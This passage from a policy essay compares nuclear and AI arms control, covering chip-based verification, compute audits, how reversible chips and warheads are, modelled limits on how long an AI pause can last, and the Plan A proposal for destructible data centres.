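Shavit's design has three parts. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, so that inspectors could repeat parts of a run and confirm that the run produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward to prevent anyone from building up a secret stock.

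Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a forbidden training run used a share f of the declared chips, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of n is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the run used 1% of the chips, sampling 300 of them would give a 95% chance of catching it, whether the country had 100,000 chips or a million. But this calculation applies only to declared chips with trustworthy records, so secret sites are as much of a problem as they were for the IAEA. Many older chips also lack the security features that the plan requires.

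Baker, writing at the same time, was cautiously optimistic. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, and all of them grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker concluded that AI inspections could be about as costly and intrusive as nuclear ones if governments first develop secure ways of checking chips and start with a limited system. This applies only to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. Baker did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, and OpenAI is one of the companies such an agreement would restrict.

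Two later reports, both used in the table, compare a wider range of methods. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into six largely independent layers, so that one layer might still catch a cheat who defeated another.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
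| Site inspections and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Usable now, with access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret sites and false declarations | Usable now, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Security features inside chips | Where a chip is and what it has run | Needs more secure chips |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs more research and new equipment |
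| Power sensors, plus repeating some of the work | Whether declared work accounts for all the compute used | Needs more research and a data centre both sides trust |

The last method works like an audit of a company's accounts. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 95% of those hours were used, the remaining 360,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running all month. That is probably too few to matter at one site, but a country with 100 such sites would have unexplained work equal to 50,000 chips running all month.

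Another option is to restrict what chips can do instead of watching them. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128 and allowing only slow connections between the groups. A 1,000-word answer to a customer takes up about 6 kilobytes, while a full set of updates to a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes. Slow connections would therefore leave most text services running but make it very inefficient to train a large model across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, and the limits wouldn't stop AI agents from doing capability research within each group.

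Work from 2026 fills in only parts of these plans. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world. This could help show that a declaration is accurate, but the paper doesn't settle how to decide whether the declared work is allowed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use, though they need many staff and don't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites earlier work which found that the most thorough kind of AI audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

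Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers substantially improve them. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.

### Which limits outsiders could check

Nuclear arsenals are easier to verify when a treaty sets an exact limit on deployed forces. New START's inspectors could confirm the number of warheads on a particular missile, but nobody can count a rival's AI chips that precisely.

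Outsiders could notice a large build-up of AI compute much more easily than a large build-up of nuclear warheads. To double its compute, a country would have to obtain an enormous number of chips and would probably build large new data centres, some of which private analysts could find and measure. There might be far fewer visible signs if it doubled its stored warheads. If two governments agreed to register new chips at the factory and let inspectors count existing ones, they could probably enforce a rough limit on total compute with methods available today.

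Limits on capability research, or on capability itself, would be much harder to verify than limits on nuclear arsenals. If two governments wanted to slow AI with as few inspectors as possible, they would have to limit all their compute, including the chips that serve customers and do safety research. They would also have to lower the limit as methods improved. A cap on capability research alone would cost their economies much less, but each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or a third party that both trusted, see what its developers were working on.

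## What can be undone: compute and nuclear arsenals

A limit on weapons or chips is worth more if it is hard to reverse. Arguments about this often conflate three questions: whether a country can dismantle what it has built, whether it can quickly abandon its restraint, and whether anyone can remove a capability once it exists. Nuclear weapons are slow to dismantle and replace, whereas a developer can switch its chips off within hours and back on just as fast.

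### Dismantled warheads and lasting plutonium

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in their regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2024), the United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, and its stockpile in 2023 was 88% below its 1967 peak.

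US warhead dismantlement has slowed a great deal. *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), from NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, lists 1,369 dismantlements in 1994 and 184 in 2020. The number fell to 69 in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. About 2,000 retired warheads were still waiting to be dismantled, which would take about 29 years at that rate.

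Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one plant in Texas assembles and disassembles all American warheads, so building new warheads can take staff and space from dismantling old ones. The plant took about 15 years to dismantle the 400 warheads of one type. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, thinks new warheads will probably soon enter the world's arsenals faster than the United States and Russia dismantle old ones.

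Dismantling a warhead also leaves its most important ingredient, plutonium, intact. The United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. Plutonium-239, the type used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a core loses only about 0.14% of it in 50 years. Some new American bombs contain modified nuclear components from older ones.

How quickly the United States could rebuild its deployed forces depends on whether it used stored warheads or made new ones. It keeps about 1,930 warheads in reserve, and now that New START has expired, it could load several hundred of them onto missiles and bombers. Making new ones would take much longer. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* describes a programme, planned into the mid-2030s, to modernise seven types of warhead and restore the factories that make weapon materials and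 parts. This is a peacetime schedule, so it doesn't show how fast the country could work in an emergency.

### Chips, weights and methods

A developer can stop capability research without destroying anything. It can switch chips off, use them to serve customers, or rent them to another company, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. It could return any chips it still controlled to research almost immediately, so moving compute out of research is a much weaker commitment than dismantling a warhead.

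Destroying chips would be a stronger commitment, and physically easier than dismantling warheads, because chips contain no plutonium. But if the world's stock of compute doubles every nine months, factories that kept up this pace could replace a destroyed stock in nine months, although new data centres might take longer. To make the loss last, governments would have to limit chip factories too.

Chips also become outdated within a few years because faster ones arrive. The Decoder reports that Nvidia's H100 led a surge in computing capacity in 2023 but brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue by January 2026. But if an agreement stopped production, today's chips would remain the best available until they broke down.

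Model weights don't wear out. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist. Researchers also remember the methods that produced the model, even if their employer destroys its records. A stolen model becomes outdated as others improve theirs, but a pause on capability research would prevent that.

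Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb also persists, but every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult to produce. By contrast, once a developer has paid for a training run, it can copy the resulting model for almost nothing. Running each copy still takes chips, so governments can limit how widely people use a dangerous capability even if they can't remove it.

A fixed compute limit also becomes less effective over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement between the United States and China to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a potentially lethal AI. The draft agreement therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs.

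### An 18-month pause

Suppose two countries stop capability research for 18 months but keep installing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If this continued, the total stock would eventually double at the same rate. After 18 months each country would have four times as much compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute (an elasticity of 0.5), each would resume research at twice its former speed.

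Compute growth during a pause undoes part of the delay. If compute kept doubling every nine months during and after an 18-month pause, the research that would have filled those 18 months would take only about 10.5 months afterwards. That research would therefore finish about 10.5 months late instead of 18, and results originally three years away would arrive only about six months late.

The restart is slower if the countries also limit chip production. The table assumes that compute was doubling every nine months before the pause.

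| Chip production during the pause | Compute after 18 months | Research speed at restart |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 4 times | 2 times |
| Stays at its initial rate | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Falls to half its initial rate | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Stops | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stops, and 10% of chips fail each year | 0.85 times | 0.92 times |

If production stopped and later resumed growing from the same level, all research results would arrive the full 18 months late. The failure rate in the last row is invented, but it shows that ordinary wear would barely slow a restart after so short a pause.

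Developers don't have to use the extra speed. Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that once compute has quadrupled, a developer that used to spend half of it on capability research can keep to its old schedule with an eighth. That frees 37.5% of the larger stock for safety research. The extra chips then make the restart safer, but only if the limit on capability research continues after the pause and each government can check that the other respects it.

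### An agreement with an expiry date

Arms-control treaties usually provide some warning before their limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the START treaty ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice. Neither superpower could have transformed its arsenal in six months. A secret AI project might overturn the balance of power in that time, and the other side would get no warning.

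In the 36-month pause from *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute doubles every six months, so a follower needs less and less time to catch the waiting leader. Gan calculates the shortest response time that can support the agreement:

shortest response time = (monitoring cost / gain from agreement) × ln(gain from secret advance / gain from agreement)

Here, both the agreement and a successful secret advance are worth more to each country than an open race, by 1.5 and 2.2 respectively. Monitoring intense enough to detect cheating after one month on average costs each country 27. The countries would choose much weaker monitoring, which costs proportionally less. The shortest response time is then 18 × 0.383, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, when the agreement is no longer self-enforcing.

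The next table shows how that date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Agreement enforces itself until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| A country needs one month to restart research | Month 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart research | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |

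Matching safety research helps because it makes the agreement more valuable to both countries, so each will pay for more monitoring and has less reason to cheat. Gan takes the size of this benefit from simulations, then applies it to an invented level of risk, so the extra 6.6 months is only an illustration. The length of the final stretch of AI development hardly affects how long the agreement lasts. If that stretch takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the agreement lasts until month 19.1.

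In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows. If both countries also froze their stocks of chips, a secret project started late in the pause would take as long to catch up as one started early. The model leaves out secret progress in methods, which could still shorten that time.

In the simulations, long pauses greatly reduce the danger if both countries comply. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80% if both race to 27% after a 12-month pause and 7% after a 24-month one. But these figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI removes the danger from the other's project, for instance by stopping it. If the second country carries on and creates its own risk, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

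The threat to restart research may not be believable at first either. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race. Gan finds that about six months of safety research would make a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable. With those risks, the agreement is self-enforcing only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before committing to a long pause, countries might therefore need to do joint safety research that they would continue even without fear of retaliation.

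The exact dates depend on Gan's invented payoffs. Gan suggests coping with the shrinking response time by requiring faster detection as a pause goes on or scheduling an earlier restart.

### Compute built for destruction

Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, would let compute grow for years before and during a five-year pause, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project expects each tenfold increase to make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which corresponds to a research elasticity of 0.7. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

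With an elasticity of 0.5, the same growth in compute would make the explosion 10 times faster by 2033 and 100 times faster by 2040. Either way, governments would have very little time to notice a violation and agree on a response.

The plan, from Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, would make the new compute easy to destroy. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this as making progress reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada, near the United States. Each country would need regular messages from the other to keep its chips running. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the new data centres and fall back on smaller reserves in "cold storage", sized to restore the balance of compute from before the deal.

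*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, defends this growth in compute. It argues that governments can guard chips, whereas secret projects could copy better algorithms, and that extra compute would let developers use less efficient methods that are easier to monitor. It cites two colleagues' estimates that a competently run Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. These are personal judgements, but they imply that a deal has to be safe both while it holds and if it ends.

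Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the data centres when the time came, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long. Both countries would suffer enormous economic losses, and they would have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly rebuild what was lost. If the cheating country had copied its new model's weights to a safe place, it would start the next race ahead.

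Destroying chips under the fallback could restore the old compute gap between the United States and China without restoring the old capability gap. Under Plan A's assumptions, the United States would have less than twice China's compute in 2040, and a return to cold storage would raise that ratio to ten. But China would still know all the methods published under the deal.

Forethought suggests the opposite approach of freezing compute and letting software improve slowly. It admits that better software could leak, and that developers might have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning is harder to read. But governments could add chips later if that seemed safer, whereas they would be reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. Nobody has tested whether countries would go through with such destruction, which is a good reason to limit chips from the start.

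### What parity means

Two nuclear powers can deter each other even when one has a much larger arsenal. Suppose country B has 200 warheads, including 80 on submarines that country A can't find. A surprise attack that destroys everything else leaves B with 80 warheads for retaliation, whether A began with 500 or 5,000. To remove the threat, A would have to find the submarines, and building more warheads doesn't help with that.

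This ability to retaliate after an attack, called a second-strike capability, helps explain why most nuclear powers have stopped far short of matching the largest arsenals. Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile and France about 290, a ratio of 15 to 1. Kristensen and colleagues report that no country apart from the United States and Russia currently sees a need for more than a few hundred. But numbers still matter to some governments. China's arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads, and the American defence department expected it to reach about 1,000 by 2030.

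AI has no settled equivalent of a submarine that can survive an attack and retaliate. A follower that keeps its data centres safe can continue its research, but it can't use them to punish a leader that has already built a decisive system. Sabotage might stop the leader, but only if the follower acts in time.

The logic of nuclear deterrence could even weaken Plan A by protecting a country that breaks the deal. Forethought points out that if China broke the deal, fear of retaliation could stop the United States from destroying China's data centres, because China would destroy America's in return.

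An AI lead might also grow. If both countries' research ran 25 times faster than today, the one that reached that speed two weeks before the other would gain a lead of almost a year's progress at today's pace. Two countries that were level might be far apart a month later. Nuclear parity is more stable because an extra warhead doesn't help a country build the next one faster.

Gan finds that equality can make an AI pause harder to sustain. How long countries with the same compute and capability can safely pause depends mainly on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, because the cheater gains a decisive lead at once. If a decisive lead requires six months of full-speed progress, the agreement still isn't self-enforcing. If it requires 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it requires 18, until month 22.8.

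Some researchers doubt that any AI lead would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* sets out several of their arguments. Spies could steal discoveries before the leader gained much from them. Inventions also have to be procured and produced before an army can use them, so a research lead of a few months might give no military advantage. The paper also reports worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defence reliable, which would undermine nuclear powers' second-strike capability. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countries could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

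If these sceptics are right, a follower with a secure nuclear force could tolerate being behind in AI, much as France tolerates having fewer warheads than Russia. In 2025 and 2026 the United States has had several times as much compute as China without gaining anything close to dominance, which fits their view so far. But those years are weak evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research, because discoveries might then spread more slowly than the leader advances. Factories and armies would still take time to change, so a follower would have more time to respond than the pace of research alone suggests.

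An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls the analogy between nuclear and AI arms control "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can borrow inspections, declarations and response deadlines from nuclear treaties, but they can't assume that a rough balance of compute will keep the peace as a balance of warheads that could survive a first strike might. A nuclear power that feared a rival's AI lead could disarm it might be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis, even if no AI lead could ever do so.
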